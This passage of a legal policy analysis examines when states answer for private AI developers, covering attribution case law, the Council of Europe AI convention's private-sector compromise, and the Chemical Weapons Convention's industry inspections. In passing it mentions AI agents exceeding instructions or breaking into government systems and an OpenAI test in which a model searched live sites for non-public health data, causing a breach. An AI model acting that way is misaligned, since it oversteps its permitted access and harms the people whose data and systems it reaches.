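In practice, most disputes about private actors concern the word "control" in Article 8. The leading cases are about armed groups.

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to hold the United States responsible for the contras' killings and other abuses. In its 1986 judgment, the court refused, although it accepted that the contras depended heavily on American support. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

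The court still held the United States responsible for mining Nicaragua's harbours, which operatives did on its direct instructions, and for arming and training the contras. A state that funds a private group is therefore responsible for the funding if that funding breaks international law, even when it is not responsible for what the group does.

In 1999, the appeals judges of the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a more relaxed test. They had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, because some of the charges against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, depended on it. They asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. To meet this test, a state must do more than provide money and equipment. It must also help plan and supervise military operations, but it does not have to direct each one. The judges kept the stricter requirement of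 specific instructions for individuals and for groups without a military organisation. An AI company would probably fall under the stricter requirement, so *Tadić* would be of little help to a government complaining about one.

Both tests arose in the case that Bosnia brought against Serbia over the killing of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. Belgrade had paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers and given their army much other support. The International Court of Justice (2007) held that this did not make the officers Yugoslav organs, since they took their orders from the Bosnian Serb leadership. A court can treat a group as an organ despite its formal status, but only in cases of "complete dependence". Disagreements over strategy showed that the Bosnian Serbs had some real independence. Article 8 did not apply either. Bosnia had to show instructions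 or effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred, and it had not done so.

The court rejected overall control because the criminal tribunal had been deciding a different question, and because the looser test would make states responsible for conduct too weakly connected to them. Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, disputed both reasons. He had been one of the *Tadić* judges, and argued that they had deliberately relied on the law of state responsibility and that practice supported their test for organised armed groups. His objection is persuasive for such groups, because their backers can easily avoid giving orders for particular crimes. It is weaker for companies, because governments influence almost every large firm in some way, and few people would say that this makes the firm's conduct the state's own.

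### Why ownership is not enough

International law generally treats a company as separate from its shareholders, even when a state owns all of its shares. The International Law Commission drew this rule partly from claims against Iran after its 1979 revolution. In a 1987 decision, the tribunal for those claims did not attribute to the state a seizure of property by Iran's national oil company, because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to order the seizure. In other cases, the tribunal attributed a company's conduct to Iran because the company was exercising public powers or because the state was using its control to achieve a particular result.

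Investment tribunals have sometimes accepted less state control than the International Court of Justice requires. In *Bayindir v. Pakistan* (2009), a Turkish builder complained that Pakistan's National Highway Authority had expelled it from a motorway project. The arbitrators found that the authority had not acted as a state organ or used governmental powers when it expelled Bayindir, but they attributed the expulsion to Pakistan under Article 8 because the government had expressly cleared the decision to end the contract. They added that tests developed for armed conflicts do not always suit economic disputes. Bayindir still lost because the arbitrators found no breach of the investment treaty.

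Trade law uses a slightly different test. The World Trade Organization's subsidy rules apply to governments and to any "public body", and in a dispute over American duties on Chinese goods, the United States argued that a company under government control was such a body. In 2011 the organisation's Appellate Body ruled instead that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. It rejected the American finding that state-owned suppliers of materials such as steel were public bodies, because that finding rested mainly on ownership. It upheld the same finding for China's state-owned commercial banks, partly because Chinese law required them to lend under the guidance of state industrial policy. The United States has long objected that this standard makes it too easy for a government to work through its companies.

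Tribunals could therefore disagree about whether the same state-owned AI developer's conduct counts as the state's. If a government told it to give cheap computing power to exporters, a trade panel would examine its legal mandate and how the government used it. An investment tribunal might need only proof that a minister approved the particular decision. The International Court of Justice would probably want evidence that the state instructed or controlled the specific operation.

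### Four kinds of developer

Government laboratories are the easiest to classify. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which released the Falcon-H1 family of language models in May 2025, is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, which is part of the emirate's government. Article 4 covers the governments of a federation's members, including emirates such as Abu Dhabi, and a separate legal personality would not be enough to place the institute outside the state. The best evidence would be the laws that set up the council and the institute, and the rules on funding and appointments. Abu Dhabi's government holds these records, but laws are often public, so a foreign government would have a reasonable chance of proving its case. Many American national laboratories are harder to classify because contractors run them for the Department of Energy. For those,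 a court might have to turn to Article 5 or Article 8.

In May 2025 Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched HUMAIN, a company that develops Arabic language models and builds data centres. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the prime minister, became its chairman. Neither the fund's ownership nor the chairman's official position would make HUMAIN's conduct Saudi conduct. A complaining state would have to show that the government used its position to bring about the particular act, for example by telling the company to collect data from a foreign network. Board minutes, shareholder resolutions and messages between officials and managers could settle this, but the company, the fund and the government would hold nearly all of them.

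Courts do not always force a state to hand over its internal records. When Bosnia wanted unedited minutes of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council, the International Court of Justice did not compel Serbia to produce them. In a 2007 dissenting opinion, Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh argued that the judges should have demanded the documents or else drawn inferences more freely. Missing evidence would probably decide many cases about state-owned developers too, since a government can give an instruction at a board meeting that no foreign official hears about.

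Military contracts create a closer link, but only for some of a company's work. In June 2025 the US Department of Defense gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototype AI systems for military and administrative use. If American forces use such a system in an operation, the operation is an American act under Article 4, whoever built the software. OpenAI's other products and tests remain its own conduct, because the contract does not give the Pentagon control over them. Dependence on military money also seems unlikely to make a large developer a state organ, since a company that can refuse the Pentagon's demands is far from completely dependent on it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand that it drop contractual limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

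The difficult cases would arise when a contractor's staff or agents went too far in carrying out an operation. In general, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party is not responsible if the party carries them out unlawfully. But the International Law Commission says that if the state had effective control of the operation, it remains responsible even if the contractor ignored particular instructions. The contract, task orders and system logs would show who was directing the agent when it went too far. The department and the developer would hold these records, and the government could classify them.

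Private developers also act on orders from regulators, as Anthropic did when the June 2026 directive led it to withdraw two models. The order is an act of the state under Article 4, and the company's compliance is attributable to the state under Article 8 because the company is acting on instructions. Anthropic's shutdown went further than the order required, but a tribunal would probably treat the excess as incidental, since the company had no practical way to comply more narrowly. A foreign customer with a claim would need the order and the company's correspondence with officials. The state and the company both have these, and a developer that resented the order might willingly produce them.

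A licence or a safety law does not make everything a company does under it an act of the state, because the government has permitted the activity without instructing anybody to carry it out. Informal advice is harder to classify because it falls between permission and instruction. Official guidance to private firms is always the government's own conduct, so a foreign state can challenge the guidance without proving that the firms were under official control.

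### A clause that covers every developer

Treaty drafters can avoid most disputes over whether a state directed a developer by having each party accept obligations about all developers under its jurisdiction. A complaining state would then have to show that the developer fell within the treaty and that the treaty's requirements had not been met. It would not have to prove that the other government had directed the developer's conduct. Such a clause would also remove the incentive that the general rules on attribution give governments to keep their instructions vague or unwritten.

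One way to write such a clause is to require states to ensure that developers follow certain rules. A developer's conduct would remain private, and the state would be judged on what it did about that conduct. Serbia's case shows the value of this approach, since the court held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide even though the killings at Srebrenica were not its acts. It also shows a weakness, since the court awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not proved that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had met its duty.

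The stronger version is a guarantee, under which the state answers for a developer's conduct as if it were its own. States are free to agree to this, and the International Law Commission says that a "specific undertaking or guarantee" can extend responsibility beyond the ordinary rules. The Outer Space Treaty already does something similar for private space companies. For AI, a general guarantee would be a lot to ask of the United States or China, since it would make them liable for failures they could not have prevented. A narrow guarantee seems more realistic, perhaps one limited to paying for damage when an AI agent breaks into another government's systems.

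Either version depends on what "under its jurisdiction" means. A company might be registered in one country, have its staff in another and keep its computers in a third. Chesterman warned in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021) that some harmful AI systems may be impossible to link to any particular jurisdiction. The treaty could list several connections to a state and make any one of them sufficient. Two states might then be responsible for the same developer, which the general law already allows, but they would need to agree on which one should supervise it.

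### AI agents that a state deploys

Attribution has mostly concerned people, and some scholars doubt that it works for software. According to the International Law Commission, a state's conduct must involve an action or omission by a person or group of people. If a ministry's AI agent broke a treaty in a way that nobody intended, the ministry might argue that no human had acted and that the state was therefore not responsible.

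*Treaty-Following AI* addresses this problem in proposing that states deploy agents designed to refuse instructions that would violate a chosen treaty. It considers a new liability treaty, which would be slow to negotiate, and international legal personality for the agents, which could let states distance themselves from what the agents do. It favors reading the existing Articles as covering state agents, because people still choose, configure and deploy them. It also recommends that the parties say so in the treaty, and suggests that they could name the registered models or individual agents covered.

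The gap in attribution seems fairly small when officials run the AI agent themselves. The state already answers for soldiers who disobey orders, and the rules on attribution do not depend on what anyone intended. Attribution is less certain when a ministry hires a private developer to run the agent, because the ministry can say that it gave lawful instructions and the agent went beyond them. A treaty clause could rule out that defence by covering every AI agent that carries out a government task, including those that contractors run.

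## The Council of Europe's AI convention and private developers

A treaty can cover private developers by obliging each government to address their conduct, without treating that conduct as the state's own. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI, does this but lets each government decide how to address it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty aims to make everything people do with an AI system, from design to retirement, consistent with those three principles. It has no special rules for frontier models, and its drafters did not set out to regulate AI technology as such.

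### Article 3

Under Article 3 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), how the treaty applies to a company depends on whom the company is working for. Each party must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), these include companies working under a contract with a public authority. This is broader than the rules on attribution because it does not require proof that the authority directed a particular act. If a city hired OpenAI to help assess welfare claims, the convention would cover that work in full.

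A separate rule applies to everything else that companies do with AI, which includes nearly all the work of a frontier developer. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from these activities in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. It must also submit a declaration saying whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain the convention's main duties, to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". A party may amend its declaration at any time.

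Every party must address risks from private actors, whichever option it chooses. According to the explanatory report, a government must do more than acknowledge a risk, but it may use voluntary measures and does not necessarily have to pass a law. A government could therefore try to meet its duty by agreeing a code of conduct with its AI companies. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, though lawyers will certainly consult it.

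### How the negotiators reached the compromise

Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The European Commission negotiated for the EU.

The United States wanted the convention to cover public bodies only. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) described an American proposal under which the treaty would apply to private companies only in countries that publicly opted in. Governments normally accept a whole treaty and then opt out of particular parts, if the treaty allows it. Euractiv pointed out that an opt-in would save the US government the embarrassment of announcing an exemption for its own companies, because they would be exempt unless it opted in.

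The Commission wanted the convention to cover both the public and private sectors by default, according to the National Law Review. European governments also wanted the United States to join because the leading AI companies are based there, but they feared that an American exemption would fundamentally weaken the treaty. The EU side then offered to let states opt out of some obligations. A plenary meeting from 23 to 26 January 2024 ended in stalemate. The law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies.

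The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the final text on 17 May 2024. Every party has some obligations concerning its companies and must publicly declare how it will meet them, so the text is neither an opt-in nor an opt-out. Under the American proposal, a government that made no declaration would have had no such obligations. Washington still got most of what it wanted, because a state can choose not to apply the convention's detailed duties to its companies without breaking the treaty. The text sets no default for a government that ratifies but fails to submit a declaration.

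### Signatures, ratifications and declarations

The convention will enter into force after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. As of 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatures but only one ratification, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three required from member states. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified in December 2026, the convention would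 enter into force on 1 April 2027.

The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and Switzerland. No EU country has signed separately. Australia took part in the negotiations but has not signed. China did not take part, so it could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing party agreed.

Signing a treaty commits a state to little. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it ratifies, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States signed the AI convention under President Biden, but Trump's opposition to international control of AI makes ratification unlikely while he is in office.

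Only three signatories have made declarations about private companies. Norway will apply Chapters II to VI of the convention to these companies. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not name any, so the other parties may not learn what it is doing until its first report, which is due within two years of its becoming a party. The EU will use its AI Act to apply Chapters II to VI to companies that market or use AI systems in the Union. The remaining signatories do not have to make a declaration until they ratify.

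The EU's declaration is the most informative because it refers to a specific law, the AI Act. It may also make the Act slightly harder to weaken. Once the convention is in force, the EU could be in breach if it repealed the Act's main duties without replacing them. It could amend its declaration first, but it would then have to tell the other parties that it was lowering its standard.

### Security, defence and research

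The convention does not cover matters of national defence. A party also does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, even if a private company carries them out, though those activities must still comply with international law. The explanatory report limits this exemption to the security use. If a developer sold the same model to an intelligence agency and to the public, the convention would still cover the public product.

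The exemption for research and development matters more for frontier developers, which do much of their riskiest work before release. The convention does not apply to research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the developer tests them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption would probably not have covered the OpenAI test that led to the Medicare portal breach, because the model had access to live websites and searched for non-public health data, which could have interfered with people's privacy. A test on an isolated computer would qualify for the exemption much more easily, even if the model had dangerous abilities.

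Parties to the convention must exchange information about risks that arise in research and in the private sector, but only "as appropriate". The convention does not require a developer to report an incident to its own government, so a state might have nothing to pass on.

### Who checks, and what happens to a company

Each party must set up or designate an independent body with enough powers and expertise to oversee compliance at home. The Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of each party, follows up on the convention internationally. It can recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, consider amendments and help states settle disputes amicably. Every party must report to it on what it has done about public authorities and private companies. The Conference decides the format of these reports, so it could ask governments to explain which measures they rely on and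 which companies those measures cover. This may be its most useful power over a state that has chosen "other appropriate measures".

The Conference has no inspectors, and the convention gives it no power to overrule a declaration or to hear complaints from individuals. If two parties disagree, they must try to settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, and neither can take the other to court under the convention. The European Court of Human Rights can still hear claims that a member state failed to protect people's rights from an AI company, but it would decide them under the European Convention on Human Rights.

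No article of the convention imposes penalties on companies or requires states to do so. Parties must ensure accountability for harm to human rights and allow people affected to complain to national authorities. Domestic law determines whether a developer could be fined, sued or forced to withdraw a model.

### What OpenAI would have to do

If the United States ratified the convention and declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private companies, OpenAI would still have no new duties until the government adopted rules or other measures. Those measures would have to address risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. Article 16 calls for monitoring and documenting risks and, where appropriate, testing before release and after significant changes. Other articles cover identifying AI-generated content, telling people that they are dealing with a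 machine, and giving people enough information to challenge decisions made with AI.

Under the convention, OpenAI might have to test a new version of ChatGPT for discrimination or for its potential to mislead voters, keep records that a regulator could examine, and respond to complaints. But the convention does not set a standard for passing the tests or a deadline for reporting incidents. The explanatory report also accepts administrative and non-binding measures for carrying out these chapters, so even a government that applied them in full could rely quite heavily on guidance. That would be harder under the articles on complaints and procedural safeguards, which require effective protection for the people affected. The United States could also make the only reservation the convention allows, which lets a federal state adjust its obligations to the division of powers between its central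 government and its states.

If the United States chose "other appropriate measures" instead, it could point to its voluntary process for risky models and to existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection. OpenAI might not have to change anything. Other parties could argue that these measures did not address the risks, but they could only raise the matter with the American government or at the Conference of the Parties.

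The EU's declaration would apply to OpenAI's European business in either case. The company would have to follow the AI Act for the products it markets there, as it already must without the convention.

Published drafts of a treaty on advanced AI give governments much less choice. The draft that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put online with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) would require each party not to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and to prohibit and prevent its development within its borders and jurisdiction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, is more detailed. It would ban training above a fixed amount of computation and require each party to enforce the ban on everyone under its jurisdiction.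 A government with a duty to prohibit cannot rely on a voluntary code, and other parties can easily check whether it has passed the law. The Chemical Weapons Convention already imposes such a duty. A duty to prevent also requires the government to act against a company that ignores the law, though the International Court of Justice treated the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct, which requires a state to make reasonable efforts but not to succeed. No government has adopted either draft.

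### Whether the compromise was worth it

Civil society groups objected to the exemptions before the text was final. In an open letter that appears in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, a coalition asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) unanimously approved an opinion that called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the convention to them in full. Karine Caunes of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, complained in a statement from the center that the text did not fully cover the systems with the greatest impact, which are in the private sector.

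Advocates of covering private developers argue that a treaty on AI and human rights has to apply to the companies that build and use most AI systems. States already had human rights duties towards people harmed by private companies. If a government can meet the convention's duty on private AI with measures it already has, including voluntary ones, the convention may add very little. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, also expected the exemption of most private activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness. "Exemption" is a little too strong, since every party must address private risks, but for a company in a lenient state the effect might be the same.

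Defenders of the compromise reply that a stricter treaty would have lost the countries where many of the companies are based. The need to keep Canada, Japan and the United States in the treaty drove much of the negotiation, according to the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* warned that the treaty would have less power and reach without their signatures. All three signed, as did Britain and Israel. A government that joins with weak measures can strengthen them later, and the drafters expected that states not applying the full duties to companies would develop their approaches over time.

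This reply would be stronger if the five states that had threatened to stay out had ratified the convention. The compromise secured their signatures, but more than two years after the signing ceremony, none of them has ratified or made a declaration about private companies, so none is bound. The only signatory to have ratified is the EU, which had argued for covering companies from the start.

The critics may still overestimate how much Article 3 weakened the convention. Even if every party had been obliged to apply Chapters II to VI to companies, frontier developers would have faced only general duties about risk and transparency, and each national legislature would still have decided what to test and what to punish.

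## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves a government far less choice in how it regulates companies than the Council of Europe's AI convention does. Each party must make it a crime for anyone on its territory to produce chemical weapons. It must also let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague into ordinary commercial plants. The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties.

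The ban depends on purpose because many poisons have legitimate uses. Under Article II, in the OPCW's text of the convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Phosgene is therefore legal when used to make plastics but not when loaded into an artillery shell. The definition also covers poisons that the negotiators never listed. In March 2026 the Director-General applied it to epibatidine, a frog toxin, after five European governments concluded that the toxin had been used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

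### The laws that Article VII requires

Article VII requires each party to prohibit "natural and legal persons", including companies, from doing anything on its territory that the convention forbids the state to do, and to enforce the prohibition with criminal penalties. Since Article I forbids states to help anyone make chemical weapons, national law must forbid companies to help as well. The American statute punishes anyone who knowingly assists. An AI developer that deliberately helped a customer make a nerve agent would therefore already be committing a crime. If a chatbot gave a user a recipe for one despite the company's safeguards, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at the company had knowingly assisted.

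Article VII also requires each government to apply its criminal ban on chemical weapons to its nationals abroad. According to a briefing paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, a Hong Kong bill therefore extended the ban to acts elsewhere by Chinese nationals who are permanent residents of the territory. The requirement covers only individuals, so no party has to punish a company for what it does in another country. This gap matters little for the chemical industry, because nearly every other country has agreed to the same ban. An AI treaty with a few dozen members would have to cover companies abroad explicitly, or a developer could train its models in a country outside the treaty.

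Each party must also set up a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and with other governments. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 192 of the 193 parties had one by 31 July 2025. By then, 28 years after the convention took effect, only 130 parties, or 67 per cent, had laws covering all the measures that the OPCW treats as the minimum, which include controls on toxic chemicals, criminal penalties and the extension of those penalties abroad. Another 36 parties had partial legislation, and 27 had passed none or reported none. The figures rely on governments' own reports, and only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's latest request.

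Japan learned in 1995 how dangerous it can be to sign the convention without passing a law to implement it. Aum Shinrikyo, a religious sect, had bought ingredients through front companies and built a sarin plant near Mount Fuji. Its members killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. That November police found traces of sarin near the sect's compound, but no Japanese law specifically prohibited making it. On 20 March 1995 the sect released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. By the end of April, Japan had enacted one law that banned chemical weapons and regulated their ingredients, and another that punished people for making or possessing sarin. It ratified the convention in September.

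Routine inspections would probably have missed the sect's plant, because the sect would not have declared it. The criminal ban would have helped more, by giving the police clearer grounds to search the compound before the subway attack.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered whether the 1998 statute that implements the convention reached too far. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had spread two toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and front door of a woman who was having an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a minor burn to her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute, which closely follows the treaty's broad definition of a chemical weapon. The court overturned her conviction under that statute. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to reach a purely local assault, which state prosecutors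 normally handle. The other three thought that the statute covered Bond, but that Congress had no constitutional power to apply it to her.

*Bond* poses little threat to a statute on frontier AI, since training a model for sale across the country is far from purely local. Congress would still be wise to specify which developers and conduct the statute covers, because a court may read a treaty's general definitions narrowly.

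### Schedules and thresholds

Under Article VI, companies may make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, but their governments must subject certain chemicals and plants to declarations and inspections. The strictness of these controls depends on which of three lists, called schedules, a chemical is on. The negotiators sorted chemicals into the schedules by toxicity, past use in war and commercial value, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's National Authority (NACWC). A further category covers large plants that make "discrete organic chemicals", which include most carbon compounds, even if none of the plants' products is on a schedule.

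| Category | Examples | Yearly output that a plant must declare | Yearly output that makes it liable to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Above 100 grams for research, medical or pharmaceutical use | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that is also used in inks | Above 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration level |
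| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Ingredients for many medicines, dyes and pesticides | Above 200 tonnes at a site, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine at a single plant | Above 200 tonnes |

The lower limit of 30 tonnes reflects the chemistry of nerve agents. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and VX contains phosphorus and sulphur, so a plant that handles similar compounds for pesticides may have the equipment and skills to make nerve agents. Pure hydrocarbons and explosives fall outside the category, according to NACWC.

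Schedule 1 chemicals have few peaceful uses, and no country may hold more than one tonne of them in total. In Britain a company needs a licence to make, possess or use them. Eleven organisations received a licence in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

### One plant, from declaration to inspection

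Suppose a private company in northern England makes 300 tonnes a year of a fluorine compound for use in medicines. The convention puts no duty on the company, but Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires anyone who works with certain chemicals to supply information and admit inspectors. Each year the company enters its output for the previous year in a secure online database. Britain's National Authority, which is part of the energy ministry, collects information from about 350 organisations and must send the national declaration to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. It submitted the declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025.

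The OPCW then chooses which plants to inspect, partly at random. The company could wait a long time to be inspected. In 2025, 66 British organisations declared plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, and the OPCW carried out three inspections of such plants in Britain.

For a plant of this kind, the OPCW must give the government at least 120 hours' notice, and the inspectors may normally stay no longer than 24 hours. Government officials escort them. In India, escort officers arrive before the inspectors to help the company prepare, according to NACWC. An employee gives the inspectors a briefing, including a tour of the site, that should last no more than three hours. The inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look in particular for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can examine records and equipment and may ask for samples. One of the three British inspections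 in 2025 included sampling.

If the company refused to admit OPCW inspectors, it would break British law and could face prosecution. Britain would also have to answer to the other parties, because Article VI obliges the state to grant access. The OPCW cannot fine a company, and the convention's penalties apply to governments. In April 2021, for example, the parties suspended some of Syria's rights because the Assad government had repeatedly failed to meet its obligations (OPCW, 2025). Governments also pay for routine industry inspections through contributions based on the UN's scale of assessments, so the company bears little beyond the cost of its own staff time and any disruption.

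### Protecting trade secrets

An inspector could learn things valuable to a competitor, such as how a reactor works or who buys its product. Under Articles VI and VIII, the OPCW must avoid undue intrusion and request only the information it needs. A Confidentiality Annex contains more detailed rules and has the same legal force as the articles, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave.

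A plant can also rely on "managed access", which lets its staff cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and log off computers. The inspectors may have to limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. The government must then make every reasonable effort to show compliance another way.

If a secret gets out, the company has little recourse against the OPCW. The annex shields the organisation from liability for its employees' breaches, although the Director-General can lift an employee's immunity from prosecution. A Confidentiality Commission can settle disputes between a party and the OPCW, but the company needs its government to take up the case. American law gives companies more protection by letting them sue the US government over harm that inspectors cause. Hackers are also a danger, and the OPCW reported blocking more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails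 in the five months to March 2026.

### Why companies helped to write the rules

Chemical companies accepted these inspections partly because they had helped to design them. During the 12 years of negotiations in Geneva, American, European and Japanese trade associations sent experts to advise the negotiators. In September 1989 the Australian government brought officials from more than 60 countries together with industry representatives in Canberra.

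The companies took part because their reputation had suffered in the 1980s, when Iraq used chemical weapons it had made partly with Western ingredients and equipment. They also expected governments to impose controls anyway and wanted rules that a working plant could follow.

From 1988, the United States, the Soviet Union, Australia and other countries tested draft inspection procedures at real chemical plants. In the American trial, in early 1989, a practice team inspected an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia. The trials let negotiators find out how much time and which records inspectors needed, and whether a company could keep a process secret while showing that it made no nerve agent. Britain's practice inspections of military sites helped develop managed access.

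The ban also cost the companies little, since almost none of them sold chemical weapons. They might have lost more if their countries had stayed outside the convention, which bars members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that have not joined. In 1997 the main American trade association warned that failure to ratify could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The industry has continued to back the convention. In *Statement René van Sloten on behalf of Marco Mensink*, van Sloten (2018) affirmed the "unwavering support" of an international council whose members account for more than 90 per cent of global chemical sales. Companies advised on the convention, but only states vote in the OPCW.

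### The inspection record

The United States submitted its industry declarations nearly three years late, even though its chemical industry supported the convention. Each founding party had to declare its relevant plants by the end of May 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing legislation until October 1998, the Commerce Department issued its regulations at the end of 1999, and the declarations followed in the spring of 2000. Until then, inspectors visited plants in Europe and Japan but no commercial plants in the United States, and other parties complained about the unequal burden. The 1998 act also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Congress could delay or weaken an AI treaty in the same way.

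The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015 (OPCW, 2015). The total later passed 4,200, in more than 80 countries, according to InDepthNews' *All stakeholders have a role to play*. In 2025 inspectors visited 200 sites in 39 countries, and 130 of those sites made unscheduled organic chemicals. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but in March the Director-General warned that insecurity, rising travel costs and restrictions in some countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

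Few inspections find a problem. In 2018, only 13 raised an issue that needed further attention, according to OPCW (2019). A party that suspects a secret weapons plant can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not. No party did so in 2018, and none is publicly known to have done so in any other year.

It is hard to tell how much the inspections achieve. They mainly check what governments have declared, and nobody secretly making a nerve agent would declare it. Governments, notably Syria's, committed the best-documented violations since 1997, and these did not involve declared commercial plants. The inspections may have deterred companies from helping weapons programmes, but most companies probably had little wish to help.

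### Two weaker designs

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 imposes a similar duty but has no inspection body and no compulsory industry declarations. Under Article IV, each party must take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development and production of biological weapons on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. The article does not expressly require criminal penalties. The United States joined in 1975 but did not pass a general criminal law against private biological weapons until 1990. The Soviet Union, also a party, ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with its own laboratories and drug factories. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

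Negotiators spent years on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations and visits to biological facilities. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect the trade secrets of its biotechnology and drug companies. The drug companies had opposed routine inspections, so the government had much less industry support than it had for the chemical treaty. A working group to strengthen the biological convention started in 2023 and negotiated draft recommendations in 2026, according to GCSP's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention*, but the treaty still has no inspectors.

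The UN Security Council has required states to pass laws against weapons proliferation without first ratifying a treaty. In early 2004 it emerged that the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had run a private network selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. That April the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports and secure related materials. Companies count as non-state actors when they act without a state's lawful authority.

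The resolution bound even countries that had refused to join the weapons treaties, because all UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Some governments objected that 15 states were legislating for everybody else. A committee collects reports from governments, and its experts help them write laws, but it has no inspectors, and a government that passes a weak law faces few consequences. The OPCW worked with the committee's experts in 2025, including at regional workshops in Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026).

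The UN Security Council could adopt a similar resolution on AI much faster than states could negotiate and ratify a treaty. But the United States and China each have a veto and would be unlikely to accept an outside rule for their own developers. They might agree on a resolution that required all states to keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

### What would carry over to AI

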